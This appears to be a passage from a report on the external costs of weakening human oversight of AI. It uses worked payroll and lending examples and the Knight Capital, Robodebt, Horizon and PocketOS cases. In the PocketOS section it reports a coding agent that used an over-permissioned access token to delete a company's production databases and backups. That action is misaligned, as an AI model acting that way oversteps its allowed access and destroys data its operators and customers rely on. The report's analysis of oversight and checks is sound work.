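# Estimating the external costs of weakened human oversight of AI

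## What counts as oversight, and what counts as an external cost

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to check its output before it takes effect, to stop the system, and to take over or repair the damage afterwards. Oversight costs money because reviewers are paid and slow the work down, so an organisation that trusts its AI enough will use fewer of them and keep the savings. If an error then gets through, customers, patients, suppliers or strangers who had no say in the decision bear part of the loss. Economists call that part an external cost.

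This report aims to estimate the external cost of weakened human oversight of AI, both per year and for each decision to remove a check, and to judge how far the estimate can be trusted. A check is a point where a person can catch an error before it does harm. Estimating the cost of removing one requires narrower definitions of "oversight" and "external cost" than those in everyday use.

### Checking, stopping and recovering

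In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The interventions they describe include correcting a single output, halting a process, and taking over when the AI fails. Treating these interventions separately helps when estimating losses, because weakening each one increases a different kind of loss.

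Checking before an action reduces the number of harmful events. For example, a radiologist reads an AI's report on a scan before the ward acts on it. Without the radiologist, the AI would make just as many errors, but more of them would reach patients.

Stopping an AI system limits the size of an event that has already begun. If an AI agent sends 100 wrong refunds a minute, staff who can shut it off in five minutes have 500 bad payments to deal with, while staff who need fifty minutes have 5,000. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, point out that an organisation can design and measure the speed at which people detect a failure, their ability to override the system, and the time a shutdown takes.

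Recovery determines how long people go without a service and how much damage stays unrepaired. It matters even when the AI has made no mistake. If a data centre loses power, for example, a hospital loses some time if its staff can still run the admissions list by hand, but it may have to turn patients away if they have forgotten how.

Having a person on the organisation chart guarantees none of this. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, gives credit for human review only where tests with planted errors, at a realistic workload, show that it works. It gives no credit for a reviewer who cannot block or reverse the action. Oversight can also weaken without anyone deciding to cut it. When agents produce work faster than people can review it, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reviewers come to trust the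 output too much, tire of repeated approval requests until they approve by reflex, and eventually lose the skills the job needs. A reviewer with 400 minutes has two minutes per case for 200 cases but only twelve seconds per case for 2,000, which for most purposes removes the check. More review isn't always better, because overseers sometimes introduce errors and biases of their own, as Gaube and colleagues note.

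### External cost and its lookalikes

The textbook case is a power station. Its smoke harms the health of people nearby, and no market makes the owner pay for that harm in the way the owner pays for fuel and labour. The IPCC, in *Market Failures and External Cost*, uses this example to separate private cost, which influences the owner's decisions, from external cost, which does not, and adds the two:

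social cost = external cost + private cost

Weakened oversight can impose external costs, as factory smoke does. But a factory emits smoke every day, while a missing check has no visible effect until an error occurs that it would have caught. At any given moment, most of the cost is therefore a risk of future harm.

It is easy to count the wrong thing when estimating external costs. A hypothetical company runs payroll for a thousand small employers. An AI agent prepares each payment run, and until last year a clerk reviewed every run before any money moved. After the company ends this review, a run goes wrong, and everyone affected, including the company, reports losses totaling $1 million.

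That million-dollar total loss overstates the external cost, because the company bears some of it. If correcting the accounts takes $300,000 of its own staff's time, that part is a private cost, which the managers could weigh when they dropped the clerk. The other $700,000 fell on employers and their workers, and is the external cost.

The opposite mistake is to measure the external cost by the company's own loss. That figure is often the easiest to find, since the company has to keep accounts, but here it would be $300,000 and would leave out the harm to everyone else. Each dollar the company pays in compensation to people it has harmed turns a dollar of external cost into a loss of its own.

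Now suppose that $200,000 of the $700,000 is wages that the agent paid twice, to workers who kept the money. The employers lost $200,000 and the workers gained it. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, classes payments for which nobody gets a good or service in return, such as grants, taxes and fines, as economic transfers. In themselves, transfers leave society no better or worse off, so the estimate should exclude the $200,000. The remaining $500,000 is real damage: shops that couldn't open, days lost on the telephone, and medicine that unpaid workers went without. The guide still requires analysts to show who gained and who lost from a transfer.

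Finally, if an employer sends in an old bank account number, a human clerk may well pay the wrong account, just as the AI agent did. Suppose the clerk would have made or missed the same error one time in four. On average, $125,000 of the $500,000 would then have happened anyway. The company's decision accounts for the other $375,000, well below the $1 million that the news would have reported.

### Extra compared with what?

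The last subtraction needs a baseline: the stated alternative against which a loss counts as extra. Srivastava writes the extra loss as

extra loss = loss with the AI − loss under the baseline

and adds that the result can be negative, and that nobody should read it as the effect of the AI without a study design that supports a causal claim.

With driverless taxis, the extra loss from removing the human driver is well below zero. Waymo reports that, over about 271 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, including pedestrians and other drivers.

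Removing a human check from a good AI system can still cause harm. Suppose people working alone make 10 harmful errors in every 1,000 cases, the AI alone makes 4, and the AI with a human reviewer makes 3. The unreviewed AI makes 6 fewer errors than people working alone, but 1 more than the AI with a reviewer. Only the comparison with the reviewed AI is relevant to whether to dismiss the reviewer. If the reviewer instead wrongly overruled the AI often enough to bring the total to 5, dismissing the reviewer would prevent 1 error per 1,000 cases.

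The choice of baseline therefore has a large effect on the estimate. The UK government warns its analysts that overstating the cost of carrying on as before makes a proposal look too attractive, and understating it does the reverse. Similarly, removing a check looks very harmful if the baseline assumes an imaginary reviewer who catches everything, and almost harmless if it assumes one who has twelve seconds per case. The government usually advises analysts to state the full costs of each option instead of only the difference between them, which at least lets readers see what the baseline assumes.

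### Expected loss, and the cost of one more decision

Since most of the losses in question have yet to occur, estimates work with expected loss: the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Insurers have a standard way to build it up. *Basic Ratemaking* (2016), an actuarial textbook, defines the average loss per exposure (per insured car, say, or per payroll run) as total losses divided by total exposures, which equals frequency times severity. Frequency is how often a loss occurs per exposure, and severity is its average size when it does. For the payroll company, counting only real damage to others:

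- Without the clerk: 1 bad run in 500 × $3,000 = $6.00 per run.
- With the clerk: 1 bad run in 2,000 × $3,000 = $1.50 per run.

Removing the clerk adds $4.50 of expected external cost to every run, or $450,000 a year at 100,000 runs. Srivastava and Sah split the frequency further, into the chance that the system fails and the chance that a failure causes harm, and human checks mainly affect the second chance.

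A single disaster can account for most of the average cost of a bad run. Without the clerk, the company has 200 bad runs a year, which cost others $600,000, or $3,000 each on average. If one of them is the $500,000 disaster described above, the other 199 cost about $500 each. An analyst who studied a year without the disaster would estimate the severity at a sixth of its true value.

The company's managers count only the company's own losses. Suppose a bad run costs the company $1,800 on average, so that the clerk saves it $2.70 a run, while reviewing a run costs $4.00. Dropping the clerk makes the company $1.30 better off per run but leaves everyone taken together $3.20 worse off, because the clerk was preventing $7.20 of damage for $4.00. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this gap across the whole economy. In their model, firms accept unverified output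 whenever their own expected cost of failure is lower than the cost of verifying, and leave the remaining risk to others.

In principle the employers could pay the company to keep the clerk. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, says such a bargain requires clear property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or private information. Most of these conditions are not met when a thousand small employers cannot see how carefully anyone reviews their payroll.

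The $450,000 is a marginal external cost, meaning the extra expected loss to others when one more organisation removes a check. The total external cost is the sum over every organisation that has done so. Dividing that total by the number of organisations gives an average, which can be very different from the marginal cost. Suppose ten firms use the same AI model, and each employs a reviewer who has an even chance of spotting a given flaw. Whoever spots it warns the rest, and a flaw that nobody spots costs outsiders $1 million. All ten reviewers miss a flaw about once in a thousand times, so the first firm to dismiss its reviewer adds only about $1,000 to the expected loss. The last firm to do so adds $500,000. The average over the ten dismissals is about $100,000, which is wrong for nearly all of them. This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers miss flaws independently. If they tend to overlook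 the same flaws, ten of them protect outsiders much less well.

### Why one firm's reviewers protect others

Those ten firms were sharing something without paying each other for it. Economists call a good public when its producer cannot keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Oversight is partly a public good. A reviewer's hour is private, since it can't be spent at two firms, but what the reviewer learns can protect every user of the same system. Catalini and colleagues argue that markets therefore supply too little of this knowledge and that firms keep what they have to themselves, so errors already discovered at one firm happen again at others. Skills spread in a similar way. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, observes that a firm that eliminates its entry-level jobs keeps the whole saving, yet can still hire experienced people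 trained by other firms, consult outside specialists, and rely on regulators whose experts learned by doing the work. Independent judgment also spreads between firms, as long as somebody still forms an opinion without first asking the same AI.

How much this adds to the external cost is hard to say. Lovett's claim that a whole profession's expertise will decline is a prediction. Researchers have measured only a narrower effect, that people who do well with AI help do not necessarily do well without it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how expertise is passed on and finds that the harm starts when automation reaches the tasks from which novices learn. In this model, automating routine work that teaches novices nothing does no direct damage, and may speed up learning if it frees their supervisors' time.

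Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, assess a related model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which people add to a shared stock of knowledge as a by-product of working things out for themselves. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, the stock settles where effort replaces knowledge as fast as it wears out, so a lasting fall of a fifth in effort eventually leaves the stock a fifth smaller. The size of the loss therefore depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, and the original model contains no estimate of that. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release, which is some evidence of a cut. But the same reasoning may simply have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count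 it. Kallel and El Louadi accept the external cost as credible and leave its size open, which seems right. An estimate based on recorded failures will mostly miss this cost, because a firm that stops training reviewers does not record that as an incident.

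## What past failures with missing checks have cost

Past failures are the natural place to look for numbers because somebody has usually added up at least part of the damage. To get from a published loss to an external cost, the analyst first establishes the gross loss, which is everything that anyone lost. The analyst then estimates the attributable share, which is the fraction of that loss that the missing check would probably have prevented. Finally, as in the payroll example, the analyst subtracts the organisation's own losses and any transfers.

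The middle step has a formula:

attributable share = (chance of the loss without the check − chance with it) ÷ chance without it

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate what fraction of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking. They cannot say which of these patients would have stayed healthy without smoking, and an analyst likewise cannot say for certain whether a reviewer would have caught a particular error. A share of 0.8 means a reviewer would have prevented about eight in ten losses like this one.

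### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of shares in the United States. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its systems sent a large number of unintended orders to the market, and the firm took about 45 minutes to stop them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the causes in an October 2013 order. A technician installing new code on eight servers missed one of them. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched it on. The old program no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. Knight traded more than 397 million shares while handling 212 customer orders.

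The SEC found several checks missing. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

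Knight announced an estimated pre-tax loss of $440 million the next day, and fourteen months later the SEC put the loss at more than $460 million. The difference matters little here because both figures count only Knight's own losses.

To work the formula, suppose that installations without a second technician end in a serious loss once in 1,000 times, and installations with one do so once in 5,000. Both chances are made up for illustration. The attributable share is then

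(0.0010 − 0.0002) ÷ 0.0010 = 0.8

and the missing review accounts for $368 million of the $460 million.

Each missing check accounts for a different share of the loss, and the shares don't add up to 100%. If Knight had tied the $2 million limit to an automatic block, the block would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss, whether or not anyone had reviewed the installation. An analyst who attributes 80% of the loss to the missing review and 95% to the missing block has counted some of the loss twice, for a total of 175%. The analyst can avoid this by estimating the effect of adding one specific check and assuming the others stayed as they were on the day.

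The ability to stop a system limits the size of a loss, so here the formula uses expected losses instead of chances. Knight lost about $10 million a minute. If the rate was steady, staff able to shut the system off in five minutes would have held the loss to about $51 million, which gives a share of 89%. Instead, engineers trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old program on those as well.

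Almost all of the loss fell on Knight's shareholders. The share price dropped by about three quarters in two days, and a group of investors who put in $400 million to save Knight took most of the company in exchange. The SEC found that Knight's orders also helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. The $460 million loss is a fair measure of the private cost, but it is nearly useless for estimating the external cost because most of the money was a transfer to whoever was on the other side of Knight's trades.

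### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission reported on it in July 2023. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had told the welfare agency. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and spent the other six on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they truthfully reported no income. The government then demanded that they repay benefits.

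Before Robodebt, an official would look into such a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. The scheme dropped that step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, more than caseworkers could have checked.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, it said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The external cost is the harm the demands did to people, who spent hours hunting for old records, went months without money they needed, and feared debts they could not pay. The commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them. Neither sum measures this harm. The government never collected most of the larger one, and the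 smaller one was a transfer from recipients to the state, which has since agreed to pay it back.

The government paid A$112 million in the 2021 settlement on top of the refunds, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Together, the two sums come to roughly A$1,350 for each of 433,000 people. This is the closest thing to a monetary estimate of the harm, but lawyers negotiated it.

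The attributable share depends on which check is considered. Putting the caseworker back would have prevented many of the false debts but not all, because officials had sometimes averaged people's incomes before 2015 too. In 2014, government lawyers advised that debts based on averaging did not fit the law, but the scheme went ahead. If officials had acted on that advice, there would have been no scheme, so the share for the legal review is close to one.

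### Horizon

From 1999 the state-owned British Post Office moved its branches to Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible when Horizon showed money missing from the till. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused it to show shortfalls that did not exist. By then courts had convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, about 700 of them in cases that the Post Office brought itself.

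Post Office investigators interviewed sub-postmasters and prepared the prosecutions, but nobody checked whether the money had really gone before the Post Office demanded it back. The investigators took Horizon's figures as proof of a loss, and the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters could seldom produce any, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records.

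The published cost of Horizon has grown greatly since 2019, when the Post Office settled with 555 sub-postmasters for £57.75 million. They received about £12 million of that, and the rest went to lawyers and the investors who had funded the case. By June 2025 the government had awarded more than £1 billion to over 7,000 people. An estimate based on the 2019 settlement would have been less than 6% of the later figure, although nearly all of the harm had already happened. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation.

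Some of the gross loss would have occurred anyway. A few sub-postmasters did steal, and branches that kept their books on paper also had shortfalls and prosecutions. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many cases an independent check would have stopped, though the share is presumably high for convictions that rested on Horizon's figures alone. As in Australia, the money that sub-postmasters handed over to cover imaginary shortfalls was a transfer, but the prison terms, bankruptcies and illnesses were losses that later payments cannot undo.

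### PocketOS

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes the last case, which involves a modern AI agent. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production databases that held the live data for the company's service. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups. The newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token, or digital key, with far more permissions than its task needed. This account comes from the founder's public statements, so it deserves less confidence than the findings of a regulator or a court.

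PocketOS had no step requiring a person to approve an irreversible deletion. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to stop their system and could have saved most of the money. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so the ability to stop an agent this fast is almost useless, and limiting the damage depends on checks beforehand and recovery afterwards. A recent backup that the agent couldn't reach would have cut the loss from three months of data to perhaps a day's.

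Salangsang doesn't estimate the loss, but he explains why the company's insurance may not have covered it. Cyber insurance policies are generally written for attacks by intruders, and here the company's own agent used valid credentials. The supplier of an AI model is also unlikely to pay. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that providers often refuse responsibility for consequential damages, which are losses that follow from a failure, such as lost business. The remaining cost falls on the company that ran the agent and on any customers whose records it held.

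### Why the losses fell where they did

Knight was trading with its own money and had to honour the faulty orders. The Australian government and the Post Office were claiming money from other people, who had to disprove the claims when the systems were wrong. This probably explains the split between internal and external costs better than any difference in the software. When a system acts on someone else's money or records, and that person has to show that it erred, most of the cost of an error will be external.

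The split may also affect how long a failure lasts. Knight stopped within the hour because it was going bankrupt. Robodebt ran for about four years, and Post Office prosecutions based on Horizon went on for about fifteen. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but these durations fit the idea that organisations are slow to notice losses that other people bear.

Compensation eventually shifted part of the cost from the victims back to the organizations responsible. The prospect of paying compensation gives a company's owners a reason to take care. It is a weaker incentive for a public body, because taxpayers fund the compensation and most of them had no more say in the decision than the victims did.

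### How far the older cases carry over to AI

Knight's router, Robodebt and Horizon were ordinary programs that followed fixed rules, not AI in the modern sense, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often a current AI system makes mistakes. Robodebt's averaging was wrong by design for anyone with uneven earnings, whereas an AI model given the same records and some payslips might well have detected the problem.

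The size of the losses is a better guide to AI failures, because it depended mainly on what the systems could do and how the organisations behaved. An AI agent with authority to trade can lose money as fast as Knight's router did. An agency that treats an AI's output as proof can ruin people as the Post Office did. In some respects a modern system would be harder to challenge. Experts could eventually trace Horizon's bugs in its code and error logs. A language model may give different answers to the same question on different days, and nobody can trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code.

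In other respects things have improved. An organisation can now have a second AI system check the first one's work at little cost, which Knight couldn't do in 2012, though this helps less if the two systems tend to make the same errors. On balance, the old cases are decent evidence of how bad an unchecked failure can get and who bears the losses, but poor evidence of how often such failures happen.

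### The record of AI losses so far

There is no complete list of failures of current AI systems, with the cost of each, from which to estimate their frequency. Alfi and Cone (2026) write in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows the total scope or financial impact of AI incidents, because nobody tracks them consistently. There are only partial lists, drawn up for other purposes.

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research institute, reviewed 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI for a report published in September 2026. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 599 of the incidents (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. People usually make deepfakes on purpose, and an extra reviewer inside a company that uses AI would not have prevented them. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) were about intellectual property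 or how developers had trained their models. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits may include failures caused by missing checks, but many will have had other causes.

Court opinions show the same mismatch. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares opinions from US federal courts with entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. It finds that intellectual property accounts for about 29% of the opinions, while the closest matching category in the database has only two incidents, 0.2% of the total. Failures or limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents, but this category has no clear counterpart among the opinions. Multiplying the number of failures in the database by the average cost in the lawsuits would give a meaningless figure, since the two lists mostly describe different events.

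Insurers see the losses that turn into claims. *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (Gibson, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report on AI losses by Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer. Allianz is tracking claims worth millions of euros each, including accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. It thinks these cases could easily cost the insurance industry a total of around $100 million. That is less than a quarter of what Knight lost in one morning, and AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.

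Allianz argues that the low figure hides a larger exposure. As an insurer it has an interest in saying so, but its reasons are sensible. Staff often file AI losses under older headings such as cyber, product liability or crime, and sometimes nobody can tell that AI was involved. Allianz sorts the losses by the part that AI played. In a direct loss, the AI's own output or action causes the harm, as at PocketOS. In an AI-related loss, AI matters but the cause is wider, as when a company exaggerates what its AI can do. In an accelerated loss, AI helps a criminal. A dependency loss starts with something else and grows because the business can no longer manage without its AI. Losses from weakened checks are mainly direct losses, and those from weakened recovery are mainly dependency losses, so a combined total for all four types is of little use for estimating either.

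Recorded AI incidents rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative counts cited by Gibson. But use of AI has risen much faster. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an index of incidents from news reports, lawsuits and two AI companies' disclosures, and an index of usage from user numbers, text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew about 3.8 times and usage about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This rate still fell when they removed any one data source, although the drop shrank to 69% without the AI Incident Database.

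If that is right, each use of AI has become much safer while the total harm has grown. But Trout and colleagues say that their incident index mixes harms with near misses, and they suspect that underreporting has increased as AI failures have become less newsworthy. Underreporting could explain some of the decline, but to explain all of it, reporting would have had to get about five times worse in two years, which seems unlikely. The ratio also doesn't account for severity. An invented refund policy in 2022 and a wrongful death in 2025 each count as one incident, and the same researchers think the worst incidents are getting worse.

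### What companies leave out

The organisations that run AI systems know the most about the systems' failures but publish very little about them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk statements the companies involved filed with the SEC before and after each one. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In half of the cases, the company did not mention the type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing.

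Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the press or to elections. In one such case, a 2024 change to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings by broad type of risk, so a vague sentence about inaccurate output could count as disclosure. Even when they counted a mention of any AI harm as a match, 26% of the incidents had none.

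Much of this follows from US law, which requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. They must therefore report harm to outsiders only when it is likely to cost the company money, so their filings record private costs. An analyst who adds up AI losses from company reports will measure cases like Knight well but miss cases like Horizon almost entirely.

Liability gives companies another reason not to disclose AI incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's editors, companies are in many ways best placed to catalogue these incidents, but people who want to sue also need a catalogue of harms. The editors say their own collection is always a fraction of the incidents that happen.

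### Testing the method

Even with complete records, the case method would have faults, and they push the estimate in different directions.

Estimates of harm based on compensation are usually too low. Horizon's victims received about £12 million in 2019 for injuries that the government later valued at many times that. Estimates based on insurance claims will also be too low, once there are enough claims to study. Xu and colleagues model a claim as the loss above a deductible, up to a limit. With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $500,000, a loss of $40,000 produces no claim, and a loss of $5 million produces a claim of $500,000. But compensation can also exceed the harm that a check would have prevented, since it may cover legal fees or damage that would have happened anyway.

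Hindsight makes the estimate too high. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and found that those who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely. A second technician at Knight might have glanced at a list and signed it, but anyone who reads that the first missed one of eight servers will feel sure that a colleague would have noticed. If second technicians catch half of such mistakes instead of four fifths, the missing review accounts for $230 million rather than $368 million. Tests with planted errors, of the kind that Srivastava's *R-BED* requires, are a better guide to the catch rate than opinions formed after the event.

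Records of past failures also mostly leave out the mistakes that reviewers make, which again makes the missing check look more valuable than it is. Investigators study the disaster that a reviewer might have prevented, but rarely the correct payments that a cautious reviewer would have held up or the sound decisions that a tired one would have reversed. Knight and Horizon give some idea of the harm reviewers can do, since Knight's engineers made the loss worse when they stepped in, and the Post Office's investigators turned software errors into prosecutions.

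Records of near misses would help with several of these problems. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. Every error that a reviewer catches is such an event, and a log of them would be direct evidence of the reviewer's value. Few organisations publish such logs. An organisation that dismisses its reviewers also stops recording what they catch, so it records fewer errors while more get through. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation crews to report close calls.

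The most serious fault is that the method samples only failures. Suppose 1,000 firms installed trading software without a second reviewer, and only Knight lost money because of it. The $460 million loss then averages $460,000 per firm. If 100,000 firms did the same, the average is $4,600. The SEC's order would be identical in both cases, because the SEC had no reason to count the firms where nothing went wrong. Without that count, nobody can calculate an expected loss per decision, even from a carefully measured case.

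These cases are still useful evidence. One bad case is enough to prove that a loss of that size can happen, which matters when an organisation says it cannot. Official inquiries can also compel people to hand over documents and give evidence, which is how the public learned of Knight's 97 unread emails and the legal advice that Robodebt's officials set aside. Some external costs come to light only when a failure is investigated. The Post Office's accounts for 2010 would not have shown that sub-postmasters were paying for errors in its software, and it took a group lawsuit and a public inquiry to establish what had happened to them.

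## Expected loss when one organisation removes a check

Without a count of the firms where nothing went wrong, an analyst can still build an expected loss from its parts and see how removing a check changes it. The simplest way to do this is the formula Srivastava and Sah proposed in 2026:

expected loss = chance of failure × propagation probability × average severity

The chance of failure is how often the AI gets a decision wrong. The propagation probability is the chance that an error takes effect and does harm. It depends on the level of automation, a number from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah set this number to the highest of three scores: how much the system decides without approval, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people notice a failure. A system that staff can easily override still scores high if they would need a week to notice a failure.

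In their example, a lender uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and an error that does harm costs $50,000. With almost no human review 85% of errors take effect, and with review 15% do:

- Little review: 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application.
- With review: 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 per application.

Review therefore prevents $1.05 million of expected loss a month, for an assumed $100,000 in staff and delays. All of these inputs are invented.

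The formula makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that harm only follows a failure, but Robodebt caused harm even though its averaging worked as its designers intended. It also assumes that removing the reviewer changes neither how often the AI fails nor how severe the failures are. Without the reviewer's corrections, which often help developers fix the system, the AI may fail more often. It may also fail less often, if the firm tests it more carefully before letting it run alone. Failures may be more severe, since an agent can build further work on an error that nobody has noticed.

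Srivastava relaxed these assumptions in his November 2026 restatement. He estimates each factor for a particular system with its controls in place, and counts misuse and harm from intended behaviour separately. This method is more realistic but needs more data, because an analyst who changes the reviewer has to estimate all three factors again.

### The cheapest level of automation

Srivastava and Sah add the expected loss to the costs of automation and oversight, and look for the level of automation with the lowest total. At that level, a little more automation saves exactly as much as it adds in expected loss:

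saving from a little more automation = chance of failure × average severity × rise in propagation probability

Suppose the lender's propagation probability is the square of its automation level A, and automation saves $600 × A per application. The expected loss is then $1,500 × A², which rises at a rate of $3,000 × A. This equals the $600 rate of saving at A = 0.2, where the saving minus the expected loss is greatest. Full automation would save $600 but add $1,500 of expected loss.

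The condition reliably identifies the level of automation with the lowest total cost only if each further step adds at least as much risk as the one before. It is also of little use when the choice is all or nothing, such as whether to keep a firm's only reviewer. The analyst then has to compare the total costs of the two options.

### Why Knight Capital cannot supply the numbers

Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital's faulty software installation. They score Knight's automation at 0.9, put its maximum exposure at $500 million, and write

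$440 million ≈ chance of failure × 0.9 × $500 million

which gives a 0.98 chance of failure per installation. They offer the case as an illustration, but they do conclude from it that failure was nearly certain and that oversight costing $1–5 million a year would have been a bargain.

The calculation treats the loss from one morning as the average over all installations. By the same reasoning, a lottery ticket that wins $1 million was worth $1 million before the draw. If the 0.98 figure were correct, Knight would have lost hundreds of millions of dollars almost every time it installed software.

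The other two numbers are also wrong for the formula. The 0.9 measures how automated Knight was, not the chance that an error does harm. The loan example pairs a score of 0.9 with a propagation probability of 0.85, and another part of the Knight analysis pairs 0.3 with 0.15. The $500 million is a maximum, but the formula requires an average.

Even with better inputs, one equation can't determine three unknowns. A failure chance of 1 in 1,000, a propagation probability of 0.9 and a severity of $440 million fit that morning's events just as well and give an expected loss of $396,000 per installation. Srivastava and Sah suppose that kill switches and human approval would have cut the propagation probability from 0.9 to 0.15. This saves about $368 million per installation with their numbers, but $330,000 with the alternative numbers. On the lower estimate, a firm with ten installations a year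 would save $3.3 million annually, which might or might not cover the cost of the oversight.

### Data that could

A count of Knight's installations would bound the chance of a harmful failure per installation. For example, one disaster in 1,000 installations gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. But this chance is the product of the chance of failure and the propagation probability. Estimating them separately requires a record of the errors that somebody stopped, from testing or near-miss logs.

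The propagation probability is the easiest part to measure, because an organisation can plant errors and count how many get through with and without the check. Srivastava gives a hypothetical test in which 12 of 40 planted errors do harm without the check and 1 of 80 does with it. The raw reduction in the rate of harm is 96%, but after allowing for the small samples he would credit the check with a reduction of only 59%. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an organisation would need far more trials, 2,995 without a single failure.

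To compare firms, Srivastava and Sah want at least 500 incidents, including 75 from systems with little automation, and a count of the deployments behind them. They also suggest comparing places that made human review compulsory at different times, but they have not done either study.

Execution traces, the logs of what an agent did at each step, could supply some of this. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate the traces of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A human reading the traces could therefore often have found evidence of the error before the run failed. But the sample included only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

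### Adding the external share

The lender's $50,000 consists of fines, legal costs and damage to its reputation. It includes nothing for applicants whom the system wrongly turned down. If each harmful error cost applicants another $50,000, the cheapest level of automation in the example above would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Estimating the external cost takes one more factor, the share of the loss that other people bear:

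expected external cost = chance of failure × propagation probability × average severity × external share

Severity now has to include everyone's losses.

Suppose a firm's AI makes 1,000 errors a year, and each error that takes effect costs $5,000. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors and cost $1.5 million a year. The firm bears 30% of any loss.

| Per year | With review | Without review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
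| Errors that take effect | 200 | 1,000 | +800 |
| Loss to the firm | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | +$1.2 million |
| Loss to others | $0.7 million | $3.5 million | +$2.8 million |
| Cost of review | $1.5 million | $0 | −$1.5 million |

Removing review gains the firm $0.3 million but costs others $2.8 million, leaving society $2.5 million worse off. The marginal external cost is $2.8 million, which excludes the $0.7 million that others would have lost even with review in place.

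The result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Errors caught | Firm's gain from removing review | Extra cost to others | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | +$0.5 million |
| 30% | $1.05 million | $1.05 million | $0 |
| 60% | $0.6 million | $2.1 million | −$1.5 million |
| 80% | $0.3 million | $2.8 million | −$2.5 million |
| 100% | $0 | $3.5 million | −$3.5 million |

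The firm benefits from removing any reviewer who misses some errors, but society benefits only if the reviewer catches fewer than 30% of them.

### How many errors reviewers catch

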